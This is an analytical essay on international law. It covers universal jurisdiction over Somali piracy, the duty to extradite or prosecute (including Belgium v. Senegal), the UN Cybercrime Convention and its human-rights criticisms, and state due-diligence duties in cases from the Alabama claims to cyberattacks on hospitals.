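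Kontorovich argues that universal jurisdiction survived for centuries, even if nobody wanted to use it, because it helped courts with a problem of proof. Pirates carried several flags, repainted their ships and threw their logbooks overboard, so a state could be fairly sure that a gang had robbed its own merchants and still be unable to prove it. Universal jurisdiction let its courts try the gang without that proof. In *United States v. Holmes* (1820), one of the pirate captains was American and his ship came from Baltimore, but no document proved the ship's nationality. The US Supreme Court put the burden of proving it on the prisoners.

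In his 2019 article Kontorovich tested the idea on the Somali trials and found a modern version of the same pattern. Shipping companies now often register their vessels in places such as Panama or Liberia to avoid regulation at home. The flag state then has the legal right to prosecute but no navy, while the company's home country has the motive but often no ordinary ground of jurisdiction. Several trials that looked like selfless acts of international justice fit this description:

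- **South Korea** tried pirates who had seized the Samho Jewelry, a Norwegian-owned tanker under the Maltese flag, in January 2011. A Korean company operated the ship and Koreans were the largest group in the crew. Korea still tried to get Oman or another state in the region to take the case first.
- **Japan** tried the attackers of a tanker registered in the Bahamas. It had no Japanese crew, but a Japanese company operated it.
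- **The United Arab Emirates** tried the men who had attacked a ship belonging to one of its state-owned companies.
- **Germany** convicted a Somali asylum seeker in 2014 for hijacking a German-owned tanker registered in the Marshall Islands.

The United States prosecuted 28 Somali pirates, nearly all of them for attacking American vessels. Only one was convicted of attacking a foreign ship, and prosecutors added that charge after members of his gang confessed to the attack.

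These cases support the theory well, but the trials in Kenya, the Seychelles and Mauritius are harder to explain. They involved 328 defendants, many more than the flag-of-convenience cases. Kontorovich accepts that they were true universal-jurisdiction prosecutions and calls them "universality for hire". He replies that the hosts were paid, and that piracy was hurting their region, including the fishing and tourism on which the Seychelles depends. This is a reasonable account of their motives. But if a payment from another government counts as a national interest, almost any trial will confirm the theory, because one can always say that the state received something. His narrower claim, that states rarely pay for such trials themselves, is safer.

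The patrols are also hard to explain with a simple free-rider account, since warships that deter pirates protect everybody's trade. Kontorovich and Art noted in 2010 that earlier surges of piracy in Southeast Asia had drawn no comparable fleet. They suggested that the difference was due to the collapse of the Somali state and to spectacular seizures, including a loaded Saudi oil tanker and a cargo ship full of battle tanks. Indonesia and Malaysia had turned down American offers to help police the Strait of Malacca, whereas Somalia's government welcomed foreign navies. Governments will apparently pay for a public good when their own trade is at stake and nobody objects, but they were much less willing to pay for the trials.

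### Where Kontorovich and Garrod agree

Garrod's data support nearly the same conclusion. He found the states with warships prosecuted when pirates had harmed their own ships, sailors, citizens or shipping companies. Outside Somalia, regional states prosecuted when they had a close connection of their own or when a naval partner had paid them to act for it. The two findings are not fully independent, because Garrod says his argument had already influenced Kontorovich's 2019 article. But he counted the suspects himself, and his count covers far more trials than the 2010 study.

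Kontorovich and Garrod disagree about what this means for the law. Kontorovich regards universal jurisdiction over piracy as an established rule that states use for selfish reasons. Garrod concludes that it does not exist in customary law in its usual sense. He would call the real rule "no proof of a nexus jurisdiction", meaning that the prosecuting state must have a close link with the case but need not prove that link in court.

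The paid trials are the best test of this claim. Of the thirteen handovers that Kontorovich and Art listed for 2008 and 2009, only three involved an attack on a ship flying the arresting navy's flag. Five more fit if EU members count as a single interest and the Marshall Islands, which has a treaty of association with the United States, counts as American. In the other five, the flag state had no such tie to the arresting navy. Britain, for example, sent Kenya eight men over an attack on a Yemeni vessel, and Russia sent Yemen ten men over an attack on an Iranian one. The owners or crews may have provided a link that the flags do not show. Still, Garrod's rule fits such cases only if the trial state can rely on the arresting state's connection to the attack, which may be a loose one.

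Garrod's inference from practice to law is also questionable. A state may choose not to prosecute pirates even though the law permits it to, and Kenya's courts expressly relied on piracy being a crime that any state could try. In April 2011 the Security Council described piracy as subject to universal jurisdiction in Resolution 1976. Garrod thinks the Council adopted this mistake from scholars. But customary law depends partly on what states believe the law to be, so even a belief that began as a mistake can become evidence for the rule. Kontorovich has the stronger legal argument, but his and Garrod's accounts of how states behave are now about equally strong.

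### What ended the Somali wave

Trials alone did not stop the attacks quickly. The IMO recorded 33 pirate attacks off East Africa in 2007, 117 in 2008 and 204 in 2009, the year Kenya received most of its early suspects. By the International Maritime Bureau's broader count, Somali attacks peaked at 237 in 2011, then fell to 75 in 2012 and 15 in 2013.

Several other things changed around the peak. Shipowners put armed guards on many more vessels, and by the time the attacks collapsed, pirates had not hijacked any ship with armed guards aboard. Crews also sailed faster, strung razor wire along the rails and prepared strongrooms where they could lock themselves in. Naval patrols became better organised, and in May 2012 an EU helicopter destroyed pirate boats on a Somali beach. On land, Puntland's regional government built up a maritime police force with money from the United Arab Emirates.

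Because these measures overlapped, it is hard to say how much each contributed. The most direct evidence is for armed guards, because ships with and without them sailed the same waters, though the guarded ships may also have been faster or higher-sided. Guards also avoided the free-rider problem, because a shipowner who paid for them was protecting his own ship. The trials took more than a thousand men off the water, and the prospect of years in prison may have discouraged others. But gang leaders could replace the young men they sent out in small boats, and few leaders appeared in court.

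Piracy continues. The International Maritime Bureau counted 137 incidents worldwide in 2025, up from 116 in 2024, with more than half of them in the Singapore Strait. That count includes robberies in territorial waters, which are not legally piracy, so the number of piracies is smaller. Somali pirates were also active again. In November 2025 they boarded the Hellas Aphrodite, a Maltese-flagged tanker, far off the Somali coast. The crew of 24 shut themselves in a strongroom, and the pirates had left by the time a boarding team from an EU warship arrived.

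## Universal jurisdiction and the duty to try or hand over a suspect

Before the Second World War, piracy was the only crime that international law clearly allowed every state to try. Universal jurisdiction now also covers war crimes, torture and, on most views, genocide and crimes against humanity. These crimes usually happen on land, in a country with its own courts, and government officials often commit them. For some of these crimes, treaties require a state that finds a suspect to prosecute the person or hand them over.

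### From pirates to war criminals

Kontorovich's *The Piracy Analogy* traces the change to the trials of Nazi war criminals after the Second World War, when tribunals invoked every state's right to try pirates. The 1949 Geneva Conventions, the main treaties on the treatment of prisoners, civilians and the wounded in war, went further by obliging each party to search for people suspected of "grave breaches", such as torturing prisoners, and to bring them before its own courts whatever their nationality.

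Israel's trial of Adolf Eichmann in 1961 made universal jurisdiction famous. Eichmann had organised the deportation of Jews to death camps before Israel existed, so he had not committed his crimes on its territory or against its citizens. Its Supreme Court upheld the conviction in 1962, partly on the ground that any state could try such crimes, as it could try piracy. The Genocide Convention of 1948 mentions only the courts of the country where the genocide took place and an international court that did not yet exist. The Israeli judges held that the treaty had not removed states' wider powers under customary international law.

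In 1980 an American appeals court let the family of a Paraguayan teenager sue the police officer who had tortured him to death in Asunción. Although this was a civil case and not a criminal trial, the judges wrote that the torturer had become an enemy of all mankind, "like the pirate and slave trader before him". Legal reference works followed the courts. The American Law Institute's standard summary of foreign relations law listed piracy as the only universal crime in 1965, and by 1987 it had added several more, including war crimes and apartheid.

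### Is piracy a good precedent?

Courts that cite piracy as a precedent for universal jurisdiction usually reason that every state could try pirates because their crime was so terrible, so every state must also be able to try people who do worse. Kontorovich thinks the premise is false. Governments licensed privateers to rob merchant ships just as pirates did, and often took a share of the proceeds. He argues that states would not have licensed an act they found uniquely revolting, and that they punished pirates for robbing without a licence.

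He adds that nobody ranked robbery among the worst crimes. People in earlier centuries thought massacres and atrocities in war were worse than robbery at sea, yet the law did not let every state try those crimes. He also thinks the slave trade is no precedent, because states needed treaties before they could try each other's slave traders.

Kontorovich suggests that universal jurisdiction over pirates was safe because no government backed them, so hanging one offended no government. A general or minister accused of war crimes usually has a government's backing. In February 2003 a Belgian court ruled that Israel's prime minister, Ariel Sharon, could face trial over killings in Lebanon once he left office, and Israel recalled its ambassador. Belgium narrowed its universal jurisdiction law later that year, under pressure from the United States as well.

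Tolerance of privateers does not prove that people thought lightly of pirates, because a licence can change how people judge an act. Most societies honour soldiers for killing in battle and still regard murder as a terrible crime. But this does not refute Kontorovich's other historical point, that crimes which everyone thought worse than piracy stayed outside universal jurisdiction.

Defenders of universal jurisdiction can also compare a government's mass killings to piracy on different grounds, since both call for outside courts when no local state will prosecute. No state was in charge of the high seas, and a murderous government will not prosecute itself. This explains well why other countries' courts might be needed, but the danger of conflict remains, because a government that refuses to prosecute its own officials may also retaliate against a country that does.

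The best legal reply is that the modern rule does not need the piracy precedent. States can make new law by treaty and custom, and have done so since 1949 in the Geneva Conventions, the Convention against Torture and many national statutes. Kontorovich accepts that universal jurisdiction over atrocities may be defensible on other grounds, but disputes the claim that it merely applies an old principle. His history is persuasive, but it does little to weaken the case for universal jurisdiction where states have agreed to a treaty. It matters more for crimes against humanity, which no worldwide treaty of this kind yet covers, so the case there rests on custom.

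### When a right to try becomes a duty

Universal jurisdiction does not by itself oblige a state to prosecute. The duty to extradite or prosecute (*aut dedere aut judicare*) comes separately from treaties. According to the International Law Commission's 2014 final report on this duty, it involves universal jurisdiction only when the state holding the suspect has no other link to the crime. If France refuses to extradite a French hijacker and tries him itself, it can base its jurisdiction on his nationality.

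The Commission's report sorts the treaties that contain the duty into four groups:

- **The 1929 convention on counterfeiting currency** and treaties modelled on it. The duty in these mainly concerns states that will not extradite their own nationals.
- **Regional extradition treaties**, which typically let a state refuse to hand over its nationals but then require it to consider prosecuting them.
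- **The Geneva Conventions of 1949** and their first additional protocol. A state must search for suspects and try them, and may hand them to another party instead.
- **The 1970 Hague convention on aircraft hijacking** and the many later treaties that copied its wording, including those on hostage-taking, terrorist bombings and torture. A state that finds a suspect and does not extradite must submit the case to its own prosecutors, wherever the crime took place.

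Treaties leave large gaps in the duty to try or hand over a suspect. The Commission found no such duty for most crimes against humanity or for war crimes in civil wars, and only a rudimentary scheme of cooperation for genocide. It also left open whether the duty exists under customary international law, so a state that has not joined the relevant treaty can usually deny being bound by it. Governments plan to negotiate a convention on crimes against humanity at UN conferences in 2028 and 2029, and the current draft uses the Hague wording.

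### How the Convention against Torture works

Articles 5 to 7 of the 1984 Convention against Torture set out the duty to try or hand over a suspect. A government that learns of a suspected torturer on its territory must take four steps.

1. **Jurisdiction.** Its courts must already have power over the case. Article 5 requires each party to cover torture on its territory and by its nationals, and also torture by any foreigner who is present and whom it does not extradite. This last requirement makes torture a crime that every party must be able to try.
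2. **Custody.** Under Article 6, once the authorities have examined the information and find that the circumstances warrant it, they must detain the suspect or make sure in some other way that he stays. They may do so only for as long as it takes to start criminal or extradition proceedings.
3. **Inquiry.** The state must immediately make a preliminary inquiry into the facts. It must also tell the states with closer links to the case that it is holding the suspect, and whether it intends to prosecute.
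4. **Submission or extradition.** Under Article 7, a state that does not extradite the suspect must submit the case to its prosecuting authorities.

The prosecutors then decide as they would for any other serious offence, and they may drop a weak case. The treaty therefore does not guarantee a trial, though it formally requires the government to act.

### Belgium v. Senegal

Hissène Habré ruled Chad from 1982 to 1990, and a Chadian commission of inquiry estimated that his government killed some 40,000 people. After losing power he settled in Dakar, Senegal, where victims filed a criminal complaint in January 2000 and a judge charged him. Senegal had joined the Convention against Torture in 1986, but its higher courts dismissed the case because Parliament had never given the country's courts jurisdiction over torture committed abroad by a foreigner.

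Other victims took their case to Belgium, which asked for Habré's extradition in 2005. A court in Dakar ruled that he had immunity as a former head of state. Senegal's government referred the matter to the African Union, which told Senegal to try him itself. Parliament changed the law in 2007, but the government then said it needed money from donors before it could start the trial. Belgium sued Senegal in February 2009.

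The International Court of Justice gave judgment on 20 July 2012. *Questions Relating to the Obligation to Extradite or Prosecute* (Andenas and Weatherall, 2013) describes the judgment as the Court's first pronouncement on the duty. The Court found that Senegal had broken Article 6 by failing to open an inquiry as soon as it had reason to suspect Habré, which was in 2000 at the latest, and Article 7 by failing to submit the case for prosecution. It did not accept lack of money, the referral to the African Union or the rulings of Senegal's own courts as excuses. It ordered Senegal to submit the case "without further delay" if it did not extradite him (International Court of Justice, *Questions relating to the Obligation to Prosecute or Extradite*, 2012).

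The Court also held that a state must submit the case for prosecution even if no other country has asked for the suspect. The state can avoid that duty by extraditing the suspect, but it is free to refuse extradition. Any party to the Convention may complain of a breach, so Belgium did not have to show that Habré had harmed Belgians. But the duty to prosecute covered only torture committed after the Convention took effect for Senegal in June 1987, so it excluded about half of Habré's rule. The Court did not decide whether customary international law imposes a similar duty, because it lacked jurisdiction over that part of Belgium's claim.

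Within weeks Senegal and the African Union agreed to set up a special court, which opened in February 2013. It convicted Habré of torture, war crimes and crimes against humanity in May 2016 and sentenced him to life in prison. He died in 2021 while serving the sentence. The Court's judgment probably helped bring about the trial, but Senegal had also elected a new president in early 2012 who was already promising one. The case took sixteen years from the first complaint to the verdict. It also depended on another government being willing to sue and on a treaty that gave the Court jurisdiction over the dispute.

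### Immunity for serving leaders

Universal jurisdiction does not remove the immunities that international law gives to some officials. In April 2000 a Belgian judge issued an arrest warrant for Abdulaye Yerodia Ndombasi, then foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, over speeches that had allegedly incited people to kill Tutsis. Congo sued Belgium at the International Court of Justice. In the Arrest Warrant case of 2002, the court held that a serving foreign minister is immune from the criminal courts of other states, even for war crimes and crimes against humanity, and ordered Belgium to cancel the warrant.

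The Court added that treaties requiring states to extradite or prosecute do not affect these immunities. It said such a person may still face trial in several ways. His own country may prosecute him or waive the immunity, and some international courts can try him. After he leaves office, foreign courts can try him for acts before or after his term and for private acts during it. The Court did not say whether torture ordered by a minister counts as a private act. Britain's highest court had gone further in 1999, when it held that Chile's former president, Augusto Pinochet, had no immunity from extradition for torture once Britain, Chile and Spain had all joined the Convention against Torture.

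Leaders still have immunity while they are in office. In July 2025 France's highest court cancelled a warrant for Bashar al-Assad because he had still been president of Syria when judges issued it in 2023. The court noted that judges could issue a new warrant now that he had lost power.

Congo had dropped its argument that Belgium lacked jurisdiction, so the Court did not rule on universal jurisdiction. Its president, Gilbert Guillaume, wrote separately that universal jurisdiction exists in customary law only for piracy. Three other judges found no rule against it for the gravest crimes, provided that the state respects immunities. The Court has not settled this disagreement since.

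### Who actually stands trial

Most prosecutions under universal jurisdiction today concern atrocities, and they are rare but no longer exceptional. TRIAL International, the Geneva-based group that leads the main yearly count, reported developments in 86 cases in 20 countries in 2025 when it announced its *Universal Jurisdiction Annual Review* (2026). FIDH, a partner in the review, gave the number as 91 in its own announcement, *Universal Jurisdiction Annual Review* (2026). Both say the figures rise every year, but FIDH reported 95 cases in 16 countries for the year before. These figures suggest that the practice is spreading to more countries while the number of cases is flat or slightly down.

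TRIAL International's count also includes cases in which the prosecuting state relies on the nationality of the suspect or victim, so the number of true universal-jurisdiction cases is smaller. But it excludes investigations that prosecutors keep confidential. A case is listed once judges or prosecutors have opened an investigation, and most investigations do not end in a conviction. For 2023, TRIAL International reported 36 new investigations and 16 convictions, with cases open in only 13 countries.

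In 2019, Máximo Langer and Mackenzie Eason published a worldwide survey of universal jurisdiction complaints from 1961 to 2017. They found that trials had become more frequent and involved more countries, although many lawyers believed that universal jurisdiction was in decline. They called the growth quiet because most defendants were low-ranking and the prosecuting states did little to publicise the trials. The likely causes included specialised war-crimes units and the arrival of refugees, some of whom were witnesses or suspects.

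Langer's earlier survey, from 2011, found that 32 of just over a thousand people named in complaints had stood trial. Of those 32, 24 were Rwandans, former Yugoslavs or Nazis, whom no powerful government was defending. Complaints against American, Chinese and Israeli officials did not lead to trials.

Recent cases mostly fit the same pattern. The Brussels Times' *European courts expand reach with universal jurisdiction over war crimes, genocide* (2026) lists Dutch and French convictions for crimes against the Yazidis, a religious minority whom Islamic State attacked in Iraq and Syria, and proceedings over crimes in Rwanda, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Liberia. Finland's conviction of a Russian for war crimes in Ukraine is unusual because Russia is a major power. Courts occasionally try senior officials. In 2024 a Swiss court sentenced a former interior minister of the Gambia to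 twenty years, but he had lost his post and sought asylum in Switzerland.

The suspect in these trials has usually moved to the prosecuting country, often as a refugee, and sometimes lives near his victims, whereas most of the Somali piracy trials depended on a navy bringing the suspects to a court. The state therefore has its own interest in prosecuting, since it would otherwise be sheltering a war criminal. Because these trials usually depend on the suspect having moved, someone who stays at home under a friendly government has little to fear from universal jurisdiction.

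### The UN Convention against Cybercrime

Cybercriminals often stay in their own country, from which they can attack a hospital on another continent. Many states, including Russia and China, do not extradite their nationals. Two treaties deal with this problem.

The older treaty is the Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime, concluded in Budapest in 2001. It had 82 parties in June 2026 (Council of Europe, *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime*, 2026), including the United States and many other countries outside Europe. China, India and Russia have not joined and are unlikely to, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Budapest to Hanoi* (2025).

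Russia wanted a global replacement, and *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism,’ ‘subversion’*, an explainer from the independent Russian news site Meduza, traces its campaign back to 2016. The UN General Assembly adopted the resulting Convention against Cybercrime on 24 December 2024. The convention opened for signature in Hanoi on 25 October 2025, and Tennant, writing for the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, reports that 72 countries signed there. Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, reports that 96 had signed by 4 December 2026. China and Russia signed at Hanoi, and India signed in September 2026, but the United States has not signed.

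Signing the Convention does not make a state a party, however. The Convention takes effect only after forty ratifications. So far only Qatar, Azerbaijan and Viet Nam have ratified it, so its duties do not yet bind any state.

The *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*, as reproduced by the Council of the European Union (2025), requires parties to criminalise eleven kinds of conduct, including breaking into computer systems, online fraud, child sexual abuse material and laundering the proceeds of crime. Under Article 22, a state must be able to try offences committed on its territory or on its ships and aircraft. It may also claim jurisdiction over offences by or against its nationals, and over offences against the state itself.

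The duty to prosecute comes from Article 22(3) and Article 37(11) together. Suppose a hacker in his own country attacks a hospital abroad, and the government there asks for his extradition. If his country refuses solely because he is its national, it must submit the case to its own prosecutors without undue delay if the other government requests it. Its courts must have jurisdiction over such cases.

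A host country may refuse to extradite a foreign hacker for some other reason, and these articles do not then require it to prosecute him. Article 22(4) allows it to give its courts jurisdiction over any suspect it does not extradite. A state that did this could try a foreigner for hacking other foreigners abroad, which would come close to universal jurisdiction. The Convention does not require any state to use this option, even though its preamble refers to prosecuting these crimes "wherever they occur". Article 5 rules out police action on another state's territory.

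| | Convention against Torture | Budapest Convention | UN Convention against Cybercrime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspects whose cases a state must submit to its prosecutors if it does not extradite them | Anyone found on its territory | Its own nationals, and people it refuses to extradite because it claims jurisdiction itself | Its own nationals |
| Must another state ask first? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Status | In force since 1987 | In force since 2004 | Not in force; 3 of 40 ratifications |

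The UN text therefore resembles the counterfeiting treaty of 1929 more than the hijacking treaty of 1970. Its clause on nationals closely follows the UN conventions on organised crime and corruption, which many states had already accepted. Even this limited duty could matter a lot for countries such as Russia, whose constitutions forbid extraditing citizens. But prosecutors would decide as they do in comparable domestic cases, so a government that protects its hackers could let prosecutors find the evidence too weak.

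Belgium took Senegal to the International Court of Justice, but a victim state would also find it hard to do the same under the Convention. Article 63(2) allows disputes to go to the court, but parties may opt out, and the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* shows that all three ratifying states have done so. Qatar has also rejected the articles on child abuse material, grooming and intimate images, citing Islamic law and its national values.

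### Human-rights objections

Critics worry more about the duty to help other countries' investigators than about the duty to prosecute. Article 40 requires parties to assist one another in collecting electronic evidence of any "serious crime", meaning one that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years, even if the crime did not involve computers. A government that punishes criticism of its leaders with five years in prison could ask other parties for a dissident's messages.

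*The UN Cybercrime Treaty* (2025), a memo from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, argues that Russia could use these terms to make Washington go along with repression or even assist it. But the Convention gives a government more room to refuse than this suggests. It may decline if the conduct is not a crime under its own law, or if it thinks helping would harm its essential interests. It has no obligation to help if it has substantial grounds to believe the request aims to punish someone for their political opinions. Under Article 6, nothing in the Convention permits the suppression of human rights.

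But these grounds for refusal protect people only if the government receiving the request chooses to use them. Two repressive governments could help each other pursue exiles and present it as treaty cooperation. The required safeguards on surveillance, such as review by a judge, depend largely on each state's domestic law, although that law must respect the state's human-rights obligations. Security researchers are also at risk because Article 7 lets a state criminalise unauthorised access to a computer without requiring proof of dishonest intent. Azerbaijan has chosen to require either such intent or an aim of obtaining data, but other parties need not.

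States are already discussing a protocol that would add crimes to the UN Cybercrime Convention. The General Assembly asked for these talks when it adopted the Convention, and a UN meeting in January 2027 will consider whether to negotiate a protocol. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) reports that China has proposed an offence of intentionally spreading false information with AI. Russia's draft covers extremism, public disorder and the criminal use of AI, and has a catch-all clause for other intentional unlawful acts that cause substantial harm through computer systems. The European Union wants evidence of a gap in the law before states add any offence, and the United States has questioned the premise of the talks, according to Digital Watch's *UN Cybercrime Convention Protocol talks reveal competing visions*.

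Anjum and Abdalla doubt that AI-specific offences are needed, because the Convention is already technology-neutral. A person who intentionally uses an AI system to break into a network commits the same offence as one who does it by hand. If states extended the duty to prosecute to broad new crimes, a government could face requests to try its own citizens for what they had written online.

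## The duty to stop harm leaving one's own territory

Prosecutors can't act against a hacker until someone has identified him, and a hospital whose computers he has locked can't wait that long. The duty of due diligence requires a state to make a reasonable effort to stop the harm itself, whether the attackers are on its territory or only using equipment there. A state that makes this effort has met the duty even if the harm continues.

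A state that complains of a breach has to show four things:

- **Serious harm.** The activity infringed its rights and had serious consequences for it.
- **Knowledge.** The host state, where the harm came from, knew about the activity or ought to have known.
- **Capacity.** The host state had some means of acting.
- **A lack of reasonable steps.** It did less than a reasonable government would have done in its position.

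Courts and arbitrators developed this test one dispute at a time, beginning with a quarrel over warships.

### Warships, fumes, mines and genocide

Britain was neutral in the American Civil War, but British shipyards built several cruisers for the Confederacy. One of them, the Alabama, captured and destroyed seventy American vessels. The United States demanded compensation, and in 1871 the two governments agreed by treaty to send the dispute to five arbitrators. The treaty required a neutral government to use "due diligence" to stop anyone in its ports from equipping a ship that the government had reasonable ground to believe would make war on a friendly power.

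*The Geneva Award in the "Alabama" Claims (1872)* found Britain at fault for failing to stop the *Alabama*. American diplomats had given warnings while the ship was being built in Liverpool, but Britain took no effective measures in time, and its orders to detain the ship came too late to carry out. The arbitrators wrote that diligence must be in "exact proportion to the risks" and rejected the excuse that British law had given the government too little power to act. By four votes to one, they awarded the United States $15.5 million in gold. They refused to add the cost of hunting the cruisers, and the Library of Congress's *The Alabama Arbitration, Geneva 1872* (2023) notes that they also rejected American claims for indirect damages.

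The arbitrators found Britain liable for only some of the Confederate cruisers. The Shenandoah left London as a merchant ship and became a warship near Madeira, and the arbitrators unanimously found no lack of diligence up to that point. They held Britain responsible only for the ship's acts after it left Melbourne, where it had secretly recruited men and the local authorities had been negligent. They unanimously cleared Britain over five other cruisers.

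The Trail Smelter arbitration applied a similar idea to industry in peacetime. Fumes from a privately owned smelter in Canada had damaged land in the United States. In 1941 the tribunal held that no state may permit the use of its territory to cause injury by fumes in another state when the case is "of serious consequence" and the evidence is clear and convincing.

The International Court of Justice stated the duty in general terms in the Corfu Channel case in 1949. British warships had struck mines in Albanian waters in October 1946, and more than forty sailors died. The Court never established who had laid the mines. It held that a state's control over its territory does not by itself prove that the state knew what was happening there. But it inferred from other evidence, including Albania's close watch on the channel, that Albania must have known. The Court found that Albania should have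 announced the minefield to shipping and warned the approaching warships, partly because every state is obliged not to "allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts that violate the rights of other states. Albania had done neither. IILJ's *Summary of and extract from Corfu Channel Case United Kingdom v. Albania* (2016) reproduces the central passage.

In Bosnia v. Serbia, the Court had to decide whether a state had done enough to prevent harm. Bosnian Serb forces killed thousands of men and boys at Srebrenica in July 1995. In 2007 the Court found that Serbia had not committed genocide itself but had violated its duty to prevent it, as Palassis (2017) recounts. That duty came from the Genocide Convention and, because Srebrenica lies outside Serbia, depended on Serbia's influence over the killers. According to Law Times' *Responsibility of states for genocide crimes*, the Court found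 no evidence that the massacre was clearly foreseeable to the Serbian authorities, but they should have been alert to the danger and could not show that they had used their influence to prevent it.

The Court required Serbia to use all means reasonably available to it, but not to succeed. Forlati, in *The Legal Obligation to Prevent Genocide*, points out that only a manifest failure makes a state responsible, and that the Court said little about what the duty requires. The Court declared that Serbia had broken the law but awarded Bosnia no compensation for the killings, because it found no proven causal link between Serbia's inaction and the deaths. This problem is general to due diligence claims, since a victim may prove that a government was negligent but be unable to prove that a diligent one would have prevented the harm.

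### The climate opinion of July 2025

The Court explained due diligence in much more detail in its advisory opinion of 23 July 2025 on climate change. The opinion does not bind states, but it interprets customary law that does. The Court confirmed that states must use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the environment, including the climate. They must pass laws to regulate public and private operators, monitor compliance and enforce the laws. They must also assess risks and, in some situations, notify and consult other states. A state must do more as the possible harm becomes more probable and serious.

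The Court also expects more of a rich state than of a poor one, and more of any state as its economy and capacity grow. But limited resources "cannot justify undue delay or a general exemption". Scientific uncertainty does not justify waiting either once there are plausible signs of danger.

The Court held that the duty applies even when many states and companies contribute to the harm and any one state's share is difficult to work out. It rejected some governments' argument that the duty covers only direct harm across a border. The duty starts as soon as there is a risk of significant harm, even if no one has suffered damage yet.

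### "Should" and "must" in cyberspace

In 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed on voluntary norms for the use of information and communications technologies (ICTs). Under norm 13(c), states "should not knowingly allow" anyone to commit internationally wrongful acts from their territory using ICTs. Read literally, the norm leaves a gap, because a criminal gang that works for no state does not usually commit an internationally wrongful act. A later UN expert group explained in 2021 that the norm is also meant to cover non-state actors. *Unpacking United Nations OEWG on ICT 3 Rules Norms Principles* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), records that two UN groups reaffirmed the 2015 norms between 2018 and 2021 and accepted that states could add others.

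The Tallinn Manual 2.0 replaces "should" with "must". International lawyers wrote it, and it represents only their own views, although more than fifty states took part in meetings on the drafts. Under Rule 6, a state must exercise due diligence so that nobody uses its territory, or infrastructure under its government's control, for cyber operations that affect other states' rights and have "serious adverse consequences" for them. Rule 7 requires the state to take "all measures that are feasible in the circumstances" to end such an operation.

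*The Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2018), an article in the Georgetown Journal of International Law, describes how the experts interpreted these rules. They could not fully define "serious adverse consequences", but they agreed that the harm need not be physical. They held that a state can be responsible if it objectively should have known about the operation, and they left the choice of means to the host state.

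Governments disagree about whether the duty binds them in cyberspace. CCDCOE's *Due diligence*, a collection of official statements kept by a NATO-backed research centre in Tallinn, shows that Austria, the Czech Republic, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Switzerland treat it as binding. Most of them rely on the Corfu Channel judgment. In 2024 the African Union also adopted the position that the duty is binding.

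Britain disagrees. It argues that states have called the norm non-binding, which indicates too little practice so far for a customary rule specific to cyberspace. Israel also considers the norm voluntary, and New Zealand is not yet convinced that a binding rule exists. The United States wrote in 2021 that it had not identified the practice needed to support a general obligation, but that a state notified of harmful activity "must take reasonable steps" against it. Canada is still studying the question and does not think the voluntary norm rules out a binding rule.

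China's 2021 statement uses the word "shall" but defines the harm broadly, as any activity that undermines "national security or interests". A government could apply that description to a dissident's website hosted abroad.

The duty's legal status matters most when a host state refuses to act. If the duty is binding, the victim state can demand reparation and take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts used to make another state comply with its obligations. If it is a voluntary norm, the victim can only protest or take other unfriendly but lawful steps, such as expelling diplomats. Japan and Norway value the duty because a victim often cannot prove that a state was behind an attack, but may be able to prove that the host state ignored the attack.

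Coco and de Souza Dias (2021), in *'Cyber Due Diligence'*, regard the duty as a patchwork of protective obligations already in international law, so it needs no new rule for computers. Sceptics reply that due diligence belongs to particular bodies of law and does not automatically extend to new ones. Israel, for instance, contrasts a polluting power plant, which a government can regulate, with computer networks, which are mostly private and decentralised. The Georgetown article on *The Tallinn Manual 2.0* adds that environmental damage is usually easier to see and trace, that it often hurts the host state too, and that governments seldom cause it through proxies, whereas many are accused of using hackers this way.

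These differences make the duty harder to enforce in cyberspace, but they do not show that it does not apply there. The Corfu Channel case concerned mines, but the Court did not limit its rule to any technology or subject. The argument for a binding duty is therefore strong when a government knows of a serious attack and does nothing, and weaker when the government only should have noticed the attack. Ireland, which supports a binding duty, acknowledges that states have no shared understanding of what the duty requires.

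The UN's new forum for such questions, the Global Mechanism on ICT security, has not settled them. Digital Watch's *UN launches Global Mechanism on ICT security, elects chair for 2026–2027* describes it as a permanent body whose subjects include norms and international law. Its opening session in March 2026 ended without agreement on an agenda, according to Digital Watch's *3rd meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism*. Global Partners Digital (2026) warned in April that deciding by consensus could paralyse the body.

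The UN Global Mechanism held its first substantive meeting from 20 to 24 July. NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), a Russian account, reports that Russia pressed for legally binding agreements on information security. The mechanism's thematic groups are due to meet from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

### A server that is attacking a hospital

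Suppose an attack locks a hospital out of its patient records. The hospital's government traces the attack to a rented server in another country and sends that country's government the server's address and the technical evidence. The harm is probably serious enough to trigger the duty. The Czech Republic gives attacks with serious consequences for health care as an example, and the 2021 UN report lists health care among the critical infrastructure that states should protect.

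Under that report, the host government should first acknowledge the message, which does not mean accepting the accusation. It should then investigate and take reasonable steps within its capacity to end the attack. This would usually mean getting the hosting company to disconnect the server and preserve its data for investigators. Under Norm 13(h), states should also respond to appropriate requests to mitigate attacks on another state's critical infrastructure.

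States that consider the duty binding expect much the same. The Netherlands holds that a victim can ask for a server to be shut down even if nobody has shown that a state is responsible for the attack. Norway applies the duty whether the attackers are in the host country or only using a computer there. In Austria's example, hackers lock a foreign ministry's files, and the host state knows of the group but rejects the victim's allegation and refuses to investigate. Austria concludes that the host has violated its duty. States differ on smaller points. Austria says the host must at least inform the victim state about the attack, whereas Italy recommends sharing information but finds no general obligation to do so.

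None of these texts sets a deadline in hours or days, but Britain lost the Alabama case because its orders came too late to stop the ship, and the climate opinion rules out undue delay. Switzerland expects a host state to close any loopholes "immediately". Since diligence has to match the risk, an attack that endangers patients probably calls for a response within hours, while the response to an attack on a ministry's public website might reasonably take a few days. A host government may take time to check the evidence, but it can't leave the message unanswered for weeks and then argue that it was never certain.

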